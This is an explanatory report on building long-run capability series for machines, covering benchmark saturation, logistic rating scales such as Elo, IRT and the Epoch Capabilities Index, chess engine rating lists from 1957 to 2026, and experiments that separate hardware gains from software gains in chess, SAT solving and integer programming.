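# Measuring machine capability on one scale over decades

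## What it takes to put decades of machines on one scale

People have tested machines at tasks that call for intelligence for about seventy years, beginning with games such as chess. A chess program from the 1950s, a speech recogniser from the 1990s and a language model from 2026 have almost no test in common, so no single set of results shows long-run progress. Researchers who want to know how fast machines have improved, and whether the pace has changed, have to construct a capability series, which is a set of measurements of machine performance ordered by date and expressed on one scale. Many of these are frontier series, which include only the best system available at each date. That suits the question most people ask, but choosing the top score each time tends to select scores that were high partly by luck.

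Scales of machine capability are usually built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to score, but each one stays useful only briefly.

### Why no single test lasts

A test separates systems only within a certain range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 was much more capable. At the other end of the range, two strong recent models would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. WinoGrande is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that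 benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common saturation is across 60 language benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, then converted this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as R approaches zero. They classed saturation as high when the index was at least 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those over five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

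The count of 29 is less certain than it looks. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which enlarges the error and makes the leading models look more alike. When they used the true n, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but fewer than one in five remained in the same saturation band. The index also flags benchmarks where the leading models have similar, low scores, and these can become useful again when better models arrive.

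FrontierMath Tier 4 is a recent and extreme case. Epoch AI launched this set of 50 research-level problems, most written by mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers, in July 2025. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch suggested on one of its pages that some of the problems might go unsolved by AI for decades. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Astra also solved the only problem that no system had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

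Even the scores in this short series are not fully comparable. On the original problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives GPT-5 Pro 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the organisation corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7, leaving 43, of which 41 are private. (A score of 97.6% would match 40 right answers out of 41.) A faulty answer key can mark a correct solution wrong, so the highest possible score on the old version may have been well below 100%, and some of the later rise may come from the corrections. Epoch had also raised the amount of text a model could process per problem tenfold in November 2025. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it then reran only some recent, high-performing models.

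Old systems rarely take new tests, because their makers withdraw them, evaluators have little reason to pay for the runs, and the systems would probably score zero. A harder replacement test also may not distinguish current systems at first. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gave five AI systems 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%, so the test could not yet distinguish those four from one another.

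### The curve behind ratings and ability scores

To compare systems that never took the same test, researchers need a rule that connects scores to some underlying level of ability. Nearly all of them use the same S-shaped curve, the logistic. Its best-known form comes from chess. An Elo rating is a number computed from game results, and the difference d between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a point:

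expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, a lead of 400 gives about 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, wherever the two players are on the scale.

Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, replaces the opponent with a question. It estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, from the scores alone. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) explains that both go on one scale, so a system of ability 4 has an even chance of answering a question of difficulty 4 correctly. Unlike Elo, IRT also includes discrimination, which is how sharply success on a test rises with ability. Some versions add a floor for lucky guesses, which matters for multiple-choice tests because random answers to four-option questions earn 25%.

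Ho and colleagues apply the idea to whole benchmarks. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its discrimination and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Elo is the special case in which α is always the same, about 0.0058 per rating point. This formula underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model.

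### Joining tests, and what each join costs

Linking places two different tests on one scale using shared systems or tasks. Suppose a system scores 76% on an old test and 24% on a new one, and both tests have the same discrimination as the Elo curve. The system's ability is 200 points above the old test's difficulty and 200 below the new one's, so the new test is 400 points harder. A later system that scores 50% on the new test would be expected to score about 91% on the old one, even if it never takes that test.

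Every link of this kind has some error because it relies on a limited number of shared systems and questions, and the errors accumulate along a chain. If each of k links has an independent error with standard deviation s, the variances add up to ks², so the total error has standard deviation s√k. With an error of 30 rating points per link, four links give 60 points and sixteen give 120. Covering seventy years with tests that each last three years would take about two dozen tests, and the error at the far end of the chain would be nearly five times that of one link.

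This error is tolerable when estimating an average rate of progress. Steady gains grow in proportion to k, the number of links, while the error grows only with the square root of k, so a longer chain gives a more precise average. Detecting a change of pace is harder because it requires comparing one stretch of the chain with another, and a short recent stretch has few links over which errors can cancel. Square-root growth also depends on the errors being independent. If developers tune each generation of models to the tests then in use, the errors may all run in the same direction, and sixteen errors of 30 points could add up to 480.

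Researchers fit many overlapping benchmarks at once, which gives several routes between distant systems and reduces the damage from any single bad link. Some benchmarks still have little or no overlap in the models tested. Epoch AI published data for three mathematics benchmarks of rising difficulty: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers in the style of a competition for strong secondary-school pupils) and the first three tiers of FrontierMath. No model in the table has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so within these three tests the two can be linked only through OTIS Mock AIME. The link between GSM8K and OTIS relies on five models, which scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS.

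Scores that close to the floor make a poor anchor. On the logistic curve, the step from 50% to 53% corresponds to 21 Elo points, while the step from 1% to 4% corresponds to 246. One or two lucky answers on a short test can therefore change the estimate a lot. The full ECI draws on dozens of benchmarks and can bridge this gap in other ways. But when one test is nearly too easy and the next nearly too hard for the systems that link them, those systems' scores are weak evidence of how much the tests differ in difficulty.

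### Rankings, equal steps and acceleration

A ranking shows which machine is ahead but not by how much. Measuring a rate of progress requires an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts, just as a difference of ten degrees Celsius means the same anywhere on the thermometer. The zero and the unit can be arbitrary. Ho and colleagues' formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so its predictions stay the same if a constant is added to every capability and difficulty, or if the scale is stretched and the discriminations shrink to match. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* fixes the zero and the unit by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

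Whether equal steps on such a scale represent equal amounts of capability is disputed. Epoch's view is that a 10-point jump should in theory be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes both positions among measurement specialists. Some defend the logistic scale because a fixed step has a fixed meaning in odds. Others answer that the data cannot single out that scale, because one can replace every ability and difficulty with a strictly increasing function of itself, adjust the curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores. This preserves the order of the systems but not the spacing between them. The defenders are right that a step in odds has a definite, checkable meaning, but the scale is still a convention, and it leaves open whether each step took the same effort or matters equally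 in the world.

The choice of scale determines what counts as acceleration. For example, an imaginary chess program might gain exactly 200 rating points a year and play the same opponent each year, starting 300 points behind.

| Year | Rating lead | Expected score | Points won per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −300 | 15% | 0.18 |
| 1 | −100 | 36% | 0.56 |
| 2 | +100 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 3 | +300 | 85% | 5.6 |
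| 4 | +500 | 95% | 18 |
| 5 | +700 | 98% | 56 |

All three columns describe the same games. Progress is constant when measured by rating. Measured by percentage score, it speeds up, then slows almost to nothing as the match becomes one-sided. The last column, the rating lead exponentiated, shows yearly gains that grow from 0.4 to 38.

The same thing happens with real series. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score, C, predicts a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. They fitted an exponential relation, time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58). Epoch AI's rule of thumb, from the launch of the ECI, is that 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. A line of models that gains 5 points a year therefore rises linearly in ECI while its time horizon roughly doubles each year. Researchers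 who work with time horizons usually avoid the confusion by quoting a doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double, and by calling progress faster only when the doubling time shortens. This amounts to measuring progress on the logarithm of the hours, which is sensible but not the only option, so a claim that AI progress is accelerating means little without a stated scale.

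Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, looks for a scale with a natural unit. His test consists of sequences with a hidden pattern, and he measures their difficulty in bits. The difficulty is the length of the shortest description of the pattern, as a reference language model would encode it given the visible part of the sequence, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps the model needs to carry out the description. One more bit means twice as much search. This gives the scale a true zero and a meaning that does not depend on which systems took the test. The abilities of the twelve language models he examined correlated at 0.76 with their ECI scores. The scale has no record of past measurements yet, and it still leaves a choice between plotting bits and plotting search, because steady growth in bits is exponential growth in search.

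### What each kind of evidence holds fixed

The numbers in a series can be compared only if something stays the same throughout. The main attempts differ in what they keep constant, and that largely determines how far back their series go.

| Evidence | What it holds fixed | Approximate years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine ratings | Opponents, through overlapping pools of players | 1957 onwards |
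| Old programs on new machines, and the reverse | The hardware | 1990s onwards |
| Comparisons with people | The human reference | Mostly late 1990s onwards |
| Studies of training efficiency | The level of performance, while the computing needed to reach it varies | 2012 onwards |
| Ability scores such as the ECI | The pool of benchmarks | From around 2019–2021 |
| Time horizons | The human working time a task takes | From around 2019–2021 |

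The long-running series each cover a single skill, and the series meant to capture general capability are well under a decade old. Researchers can't simply join them, because there is no agreed way to convert rating points into hours of human work or savings in computation.

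## Chess engine ratings since 1957

Chess has given researchers their longest capability series because people have kept game results since programs first played. A Swedish enthusiasts' club rated chess engines, the programs that choose the moves, for almost forty years, and academic researchers later extended the record back to 1957. The Elo scale has no maximum, but it has become much less able to distinguish between the strongest engines, which makes the last fifteen years of ratings hard to interpret.

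### How the Swedish list worked

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (Svenska schackdatorföreningen, SSDF) played engines against one another and published ratings from 1984 until the end of 2023. Each entry on its list was for a program running on a specific machine, so the same program could appear more than once. In July 2002, Hiarcs 8.0 had a rating of 2591 on a 450 MHz computer and 2671 on a 1200 MHz one, according to ChessBase's *Fritz tops the computer lists* (2002). The previous version, Hiarcs 7.32, was rated 64 points lower on the slower machine.

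Each side had two hours for its first 40 moves and an hour for every 20 after that, a slow pace also used in serious human tournaments. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* gives a 95% interval beside each rating. The volunteers kept old machines in the pool. The blogger hippke (2021) reports in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* that by 2021 the list rested on 155,019 games between 397 computers, some of them 2 MHz machines from 1984. Engines from different decades rarely played each other, but chains of shared opponents connected them.

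Games between engines determine only the differences between their ratings, so the SSDF occasionally shifted its whole list to make the numbers comparable with human ratings. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* records half a dozen cuts between 1985 and 1989, totaling about 180 points, and another of 100 points in 2000, because the list made the top engines look too strong compared with human players.

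The 2000 calibration lowered the ratings but did not change the measured rate of improvement if the older figures were lowered too, as they seem to have been. Rebel 6.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium had 2415 points on the December 1996 list, as hippke notes, but the usual table of year-end leaders gives only 2337 for the 1996 leader, the newer Rebel 8.0 on the same kind of machine. That is hard to explain unless the table includes the 2000 cut. It is less clear whether the table also accounts for the cuts of the 1980s. If its 1984 figure predates them, engines gained about 180 points more by 2000 than the table shows.

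Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses SSDF figures for 1985 to 2019 taken from a Chess.com video. Its compilers copied the figures by hand because they could not find them in another format.

### Gaps between engines and gaps between people

The SSDF subtracted a constant from all its ratings, which was arguably the wrong correction. In *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* (May 2000), Tomic argued that the list rated the top programs too high and the bottom ones too low, so the gaps between ratings were too wide. Engines of the time shared the same strengths (short-range tactics, prepared openings, endgame tables) and the same weakness in strategy. When two players differ mainly in one respect, the one that is slightly better at it wins repeatedly. Humans differ from engines, and from each other, in more ways, so the same improvement affects results against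 humans less. Tomic proposed replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with something between 200 and 300 for games between computers, which would shrink every gap by a quarter to a half.

Evidence from human tournaments gives this some support. Sonas (2003), in *Computers vs computers and humans*, found that the strongest programs scored progressively worse than expected once they were more than 100 points ahead of a human opponent, and better than expected against players rated above 2600. In both cases the programs' results depended less on the opponent's rating than the Elo curve predicts. At one event in Argentina, Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 against a field of grandmasters and the same against a field averaging 120 points lower. These were early findings from few games. They do suggest that the overall level of the SSDF list was about right, since Sonas put the best programs at roughly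 2700 to 2800 and the list's leader at the end of 2003 had 2791.

Rating gains are stretched most obviously when an engine plays its own earlier versions. Stockfish, a free engine that has led most lists in recent years, gained 631 points between versions 3 and 13 in its developers' own tests, which pit new versions against old. On an independent list with many different opponents, hippke found a gain of 379 points. The releases span about eight years, so the average gain was 79 points a year in the developers' tests and 47 on the independent list.

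### The leaders from 1984 to 2023

The SSDF's year-end leaders rose by 1955 points in 39 years, at a very uneven pace.

| Year-end | Leading program | Rating | Average change per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | 2607 | +61 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2935 | +47 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 | +303 |
| 2012 | Deep Rybka 4 | 3221 | −4 |
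| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3573 | +44 |
| 2023 | Lc0 0.26.3 | 3586 | +4 |

The leading engines gained 61 rating points a year from 1984 to 2000 and 41 a year from 2007 to 2023. The later rate depends on the starting year, because the biggest jump in the record came between 2007 and 2008. Counting from 2008 leaves out that jump and lowers the rate to 23 points a year, less than half the 1984–2000 rate.

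A new engine and a faster computer together caused practically all of the 303-point jump. The SSDF had run its leading engines on a 1200 MHz Athlon since 2001, and critics complained that its computers were out of date. In 2008 it brought in a 2.4 GHz machine with four processor cores, and the same list introduced Rybka 3. The volunteers later tested the new engine on the old machine as well, to separate the two effects. On the Athlon, Deep Rybka 3 was 141 points above its predecessor, and the new computer added another 161, according to ChessBase's *Rybka, Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* (2008).

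The split is approximate, since the Athlon figure comes from 190 games and has a margin of error of about 50 points either way. The hardware effect looks similar for other engines, though. On the same list, Fritz 11 gained 166 points from the new machine and Deep Shredder 11 gained 130. Part of the gain came from the extra cores. *CEGT* (2008), a separate German-run list, rated Rybka 3 at 3110 on one processor and 3201 on four.

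AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies progress, examined the series for sudden breaks, measuring each by how many years of earlier progress arrived at once. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* reports a four-year break in 2008 and none of ten years or more. A rough calculation gives the same answer, since the leaders had gained 57 points a year up to 2007 and the jump exceeded a normal year's gain by 246 points, or 4.3 years' worth. Measured against the slower pace of 2000 to 2007, the break is five and a half years. AI Impacts also quotes Katja Grace, who noticed that two other lists jumped when Rybka 3 appeared, although their hardware had not changed. So Rybka 3 was a real advance, worth perhaps two or three years of normal progress, and the rest of the jump reflects when the SSDF replaced its computers.

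The flat years that followed are also suspect. Every year-end leader between 2008 and 2012 was a version of Rybka, but in March 2013 Houdini 3 was 118 points ahead of Rybka 4.1 on the independent list reproduced in *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4*. Houdini never appears among the SSDF's year-end leaders, which suggests that the volunteers did not test it. The last plateau may have a similar cause. Stockfish's developers released five more versions between July 2021 and June 2023, but the SSDF's leader in both of its final years was Lc0 0.26.3. A few volunteers playing games that last most of a day cannot test every engine, and the series understates the frontier when they miss the strongest ones.

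### Back to 1957

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, assembled a longer series from chess associations' records, research papers, books and databases. It runs from the program Alex Bernstein wrote for an IBM mainframe in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 at the 2019 World Computer Chess Championship. They fitted a straight line and found an average gain of 37.6 Elo points a year, or about 2,330 over the 62 years.

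The early ratings are rough. MacHack IV, the first program to enter a tournament, drew one game and lost four. That 10% score implies a rating 382 points below its opponents, but if it had drawn one of the games it lost, the gap would have been 241 points.

Until 2006 the ratings come from games against people. After that, Thompson and colleagues used world championship games between computers, because the programs had become superhuman. The axis is labelled Elo throughout, but a gain of 100 points means a better expected score against human players before 2006 and against other engines afterwards. If Tomic was right that games between engines stretch the scale, a 100-point gain against engines corresponds to only 50 to 75 points against people.

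A 100-point error in level where the two series join would change the 62-year average by less than two points a year. A change in the size of a rating point is more serious because it alters every later slope. Ratings from engine games could make progress after 2006 look faster than it would have looked in games against people, which could hide a real slowdown. The average of 37.6 points a year is therefore a fair summary of the whole period, but it does not establish whether the pace changed around 2006.

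New games can no longer correct the link between human and engine ratings. Thompson and colleagues put Stockfish at 3547 in July 2021, 665 points above the highest rating any person has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in May 2014. At that gap, the Elo formula gives the human about 2% of the points. Carlsen's expected score over a hundred games would be 3.7 points if the true gap were 565 and 1.2 if it were 765. Distinguishing between the two would take a match of hundreds of games, nearly all of which the world's best player would lose.

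### The record up to 2026

Another group of volunteers has run the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) since 2005. Their faster games produce far more data. The CCRL (2026) blitz list, dated 16 May, uses almost two million games by 2,782 programs. The testers also give every engine the same general set of openings, up to 12 moves deep, whereas engines on the Swedish list could use an opening book written specially for them.

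The ratings of two old engines suggest that this list's scale has drifted little. Critter 1.6a and Rybka 4.1 appear on the list in both 2013 and 2026 with the same number of processors. Critter's rating rose from 3224 to 3232 and Rybka's from 3202 to 3212, which is negligible compared with the progress of the top engines.

Houdini 3 led the CCRL list in March 2013 with 3320 points, followed by Stockfish 14 in July 2021 with 3745 and Stockfish 17.1 in May 2026 with 3792. The top rating rose by 51 points a year over the first eight years and by 10 a year over the next five. The 2026 leader had eight processors and the 2013 leader four, so software alone gained somewhat less over the whole period. Ratings on the Swedish SSDF list flattened at about the same time, after 2020. Gaps in that list's coverage cannot explain the slowdown in CCRL's ratings.

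The top engines' ratings have also moved closer together. In 2013 the second engine was 96 points behind the first. In 2026, 41 engines, including the leader, were within 100 points of the top rating, and the published margins of error near the top were 10 to 14 points. With gaps this small, the list can rank engines in the wrong order. In September 2024 a user pointed out in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (Sicilian101, 2024) that CCRL's slower list placed Stockfish 16.1 below the older version 16, and version 17 lower still.

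### Whether engines really slowed down

Much of the bunching comes from draws. In the discussion thread *CCRL draw percentage?*, Dan Cooper estimated from CCRL's games between four-processor engines that evenly matched engines drew 47% of the time in 2007 and 58% in 2012. On the May 2026 blitz list, the top ten engines drew between 75% and 90% of their games.

Draws pull scores towards 50%, which corresponds to equal strength on the Elo curve. If the stronger of two engines wins three out of every four decisive games and they draw 47% of the time, it scores 63% and leads by 94 Elo points. If they draw 85% of the time, it scores 54% and leads by 26 points, although it still wins the same share of decisive games.

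Stockfish 17.1, the current leader, scored 62.2% over 3,086 games, 74.8% of which were drawn. It won roughly 765 games and lost about a dozen, a ratio of about sixty to one, though its opponents were rated only 76 points lower on average.

Some testers have tried leaving out drawn games. In the thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Schröder recalculated a rating list this way and got 4098 for Stockfish 13, from 1,157 wins and 46 losses. Another contributor remarks that such ratings do not shrink when engines get more time. But they ignore the many games in which the weaker engine managed to draw.

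The choice of openings matters for the same reason. From a balanced start, two strong engines tend to draw, while a start that is close to winning for one side produces more decisive games. Shuffling the pieces on the back row, as in the variant called Chess960, also spreads the engines out. On CCRL's ordinary blitz list the engine Torch v4 leads Dragon 3.3 by 22 points and Black Marlin 9.0 by 156. On the Chess960 list published by Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, the same leads are 83 and 334. (The Chess960 games are somewhat faster, which probably accounts for part of the difference.)

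If draws are hiding progress, the slowdown should be worst in long games, where engines make fewer mistakes, and mild or absent in very short ones. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates ten years of Stockfish versions on one computer at three speeds, so its ratings can be used to test this. Version 12, released in September 2020, should be treated separately because it was the first to judge positions with a small neural network and brought a separate jump in rating.

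| Starting time per side | Versions 8 to 11 (2016–2020), points a year | Version 11 to 12, total points | Versions 12 to 18 (2020–2026), points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 39 | 168 | 42 |
| 60 seconds | 32 | 105 | 26 |
| 2 minutes 24 seconds | 41 | 90 | 25 |

Stockfish improved as quickly after 2020 as before in the fastest games, but its yearly gain fell by about 40% in the slowest. Compression would produce this pattern. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one engine and the index gives no margins of error. An error of 20 points would change the earlier yearly figures by six points. Even the slowest of these games are much shorter than the SSDF's, which lasted for hours.

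The slowdown from 61 points a year to 23 is mostly misleading. The 2008 starting point exaggerates it, as does the absence of strong engines from the Swedish list. CCRL's leaders gained 51 points a year between 2013 and 2021, not far below the pace of the 1980s and 1990s. The slowdown since about 2020 is real in that each new engine scores only slightly better than the last in ordinary chess. But it is weak evidence that the engines themselves are improving more slowly, because at the top of the scale large and small improvements now lead to nearly the same result, a draw.

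## Old programs on new machines, and new programs on old ones

Chess programs and the computers that run them both improved enormously over the decades covered by the rating lists, which alone can't show which contributed more to the rise in ratings. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by running old programs on modern machines, or modern programs on old or artificially slowed ones, and measuring how much performance changes. The split matters for forecasting because hardware and software improve for different reasons and may not keep improving at the same pace.

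### Slowing a modern engine down

In August 2020 hippke estimated that Stockfish 8, a chess engine from 2016, would need only a 486 processor running at 100 MHz to match Garry Kasparov. Home users could buy that processor in 1994. Kasparov was world champion when he lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. If the estimate is right, an ordinary PC could have beaten him three years earlier, had anyone known how to write the program.

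A year later, the blogger repeated the test with a more careful design, described in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (hippke, 2021). The test simulated old computers by shortening the thinking time, since an engine examines fewer positions per move on a slower machine or with less time. Stockfish 8 played a copy of itself that had half as much time, and the test repeated this for twelve halvings in all. The starting point was the engine's rating of 3302 on the CCRL list, at about 17.5 million positions per move.

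| Positions examined per move | Estimated rating | Points lost per halving since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 24 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 76 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 179 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 268 |

Doubling the speed adds more than 250 points to Stockfish's rating when it runs very slowly and about 24 when it runs fast. These diminishing returns explain much of the disagreement about hardware in chess.

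To assign years to the rows, hippke replaced the general processor-speed figures used in the first estimate with speeds that Stockfish 8 had reached on old processors. This moved the date when Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov to about 1997. The PC engines of the period did not reach that level until about 2006, so Stockfish 8's head start shrank from about 15 years to about 10.

The revised date of 1997 is uncertain, and the evidence points to an earlier one. In hippke's own data, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 positions a second. At 22.5 seconds a move, the pace used for the 3302 rating, it would examine about 140,000 positions per move and rate near 2980, well above Kasparov's 2860. Games between copies of one engine also tend to exaggerate rating gaps, so a slowed Stockfish was probably stronger than the ladder suggests. Nobody had tuned Stockfish 8 for old chips either,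 and hippke thought this might make it a few times slower than it could be. The original estimate of 1994 may therefore not have been far off.

### Speeding old engines up

The reverse test runs an old engine on modern hardware. In hippke's tests, which used games of 30 seconds or less, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster in the same period. The software gain equals five doublings and the hardware gain three, so software accounted for five of the eight doublings, or about 62%.

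The answer is less settled when measured in rating points. With eight times as much computation, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points, which is 50% of the 379-point gap between the two versions on an independent list and 30% of the 631-point gap in the developers' own tests. The 30% figure is probably fairer, because the 189 points also came from games between versions of Stockfish.

For a longer span, hippke chose Rebel 6, a leading engine of the mid-1990s. Early versions of the more famous Fritz can't communicate with modern testing software, and Rebel needed an adaptor so slow that it would have lost games on time without an extra allowance. Rebel lost all 1,000 games in a first run, a result that establishes a large gap but can't measure its size. In a second run of 1,911 games on a rented server, Rebel drew 18, all with the white pieces, and won none.

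That score implies a gap of 941 points, give or take 63. Using a rating of 3630 for Stockfish 13, hippke put Rebel on modern hardware at 2689, which is 274 points above its 1996 rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Hardware therefore accounted for 23% of the 1,215-point gain from Rebel in 1996 to Stockfish 13, and software for 77%. Given the margin of error alone, hardware's share could be anywhere from 17% to 28%.

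The 23% is probably too low, because the old and new games had very different time limits. The rented processor was about 200 times as fast as the Pentium, but engines had three minutes a move on the Swedish list that supplied the 2415 and only about two seconds in the replay. Rebel therefore did only two or three times as much calculation per move as in 1996, so its small gain is not surprising. Hippke noticed that 274 points looked small for a 200-fold increase and explained it by diminishing returns, which surely play some part. The subtraction also combines ratings from two lists with different zero points, since no year-end leader on the Swedish list ever reached 3630. An offset of 100 points between them would change the hardware share to 16% or 28%, depending on its direction.

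A simpler comparison avoids most of these problems. Stockfish 13 with 0.026 seconds a move matched Rebel with 21 seconds, about 800 times as long. If hardware became 200 times faster over the same quarter of a century, software contributed 9.6 doublings and hardware 7.6, so software's share was 56%. That is close to the 62% from the two versions of Stockfish, while hippke's shares in rating points range from 50% to 77%. All of these numbers come from one person testing two families of engine, nearly always in very fast games, but they suggest that better programming has improved computer chess slightly more than faster machines have since the mid-1990s.

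### Why a regression favours hardware

Thompson and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. Across 31 chess programs, computing power explained 88% of the variation in Elo ratings, and a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more points. They attributed the remaining 12% to other causes, such as better algorithms that do not depend on computing power.

The 88% measures how closely ratings track computing power, but it does not show that computing power caused the gains. Software improved over the same decades, so its effect is hard to separate from that of hardware. Suppose faster hardware alone adds 121 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, and better programming adds 17 points a year on any hardware. Computing power in chess grew tenfold about every seven years, so programming would add about as much as hardware in that time. A regression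 on computing power alone would then show about 242 points per tenfold increase and a nearly perfect fit, although hardware had caused only half of the gain.

Thompson and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue for causation by citing engineering experiments in which more computing produced better results, and the large sums people kept paying for faster machines. They acknowledge that this argument is weaker for chess after 1997, when the cost of the machines fell. The Rebel and Stockfish tests cover a period that falls almost entirely after 1997.

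The two methods also separate hardware gains from software gains differently. Thompson and colleagues measured computing power in chess by positions examined per second, which a programmer can raise on the same machine by writing faster code. They conclude that the contribution of computing power includes "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". For example, a program from 1996 can't spread its search over 16 processor cores, so somebody has to write one that can. The regression counts the gain from that new program as hardware. A replay with the old program doesn't capture this gain, so it is counted as software.

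The results also differ on diminishing returns. The regression's 242 points per tenfold increase is equivalent to 73 per doubling, at every level of play. In hippke's ladder, Stockfish gained about that much only in the middle, with far more at the bottom and far less at the top. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes experiments from the 1970s in which the programmer Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other. Each extra move of lookahead added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. An extra move takes about six times the speed, so the gain in that range was about 257 points per tenfold increase, close to the regression's 242.

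So for the weak programs of the early decades, hardware alone could have produced gains as fast as those Thompson and colleagues measured. Grace doubts that it did, because that would leave almost no software progress between 1978 and 1989. Belle was also playing itself, which inflates the result. Still, hardware very probably accounted for a larger share of the gains in the 1960s and 1970s than it has since, and a regression over all 62 years averages the two periods.

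### Logic solvers and the missing combination

Chess replays usually leave out one of the four combinations of old and new programs and machines, so they can't show how much software and hardware depend on each other. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested all four in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. The researchers ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 server, giving each solver 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas.

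| Average share of formulas solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 26.3% | 40.0% | 13.7 points |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 46.8% | 95.5% | 48.7 points |
| Gain from software | 20.5 points | 55.5 points | |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 formulas on average, while old solvers on the new computer solved 80. The two groups tied at 124 when every formula solved by any of a group's three solvers was counted. Fichte and colleagues concluded that software has mattered at least as much as hardware.

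The total improvement in the table is 69.2 percentage points. The new software adds 20.5 points (30% of the total) if it is introduced before the new hardware, and 55.5 points (80%) if it is introduced after. Neither order is more correct, because most of the improvement came from having both at once. Any single figure for software's share of the improvement, in chess or elsewhere, therefore depends on which program or machine the experimenter held fixed.

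This is partly because programmers write for the computers they have. MapleSat19, which won the main SAT competition of 2019, solved the most formulas on the new computer (195) but the fewest of the three modern solvers on the old one (77). The researchers suspect its designers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

The result also depends on which solvers are compared. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 formulas on the old machine and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, solved 37 and 93. If Grasp had been the only old solver, twenty years of hardware progress would appear to have contributed almost nothing. Fichte and colleagues left out some solvers from around 1998 to 2000 that used an earlier approach and solved fewer than 20 formulas even on the new machine. Including them would have made software progress look larger. The researchers also limited the modern hardware's advantage by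 allowing each run only 512 MB of memory and not letting solvers divide their work among several processors. They had to search old disks and mailboxes for the programs, and found only a runnable copy of siege, whose source code seems to be lost.

### Integer programming and the six domains

The largest software gains on record come from mixed-integer programming, which looks for the best plan under linear constraints when some quantities, such as the number of aircraft on a route, must be whole numbers. Grace reports a test by Robert Bixby, who helped create two of the leading commercial solvers. Bixby ran successive versions of one of them, CPLEX, on 1,852 practical problems, apparently all on the same hardware. From the 1991 version to the 2007 version, speed roughly doubled every year, which compounds to a factor in the tens of thousands.

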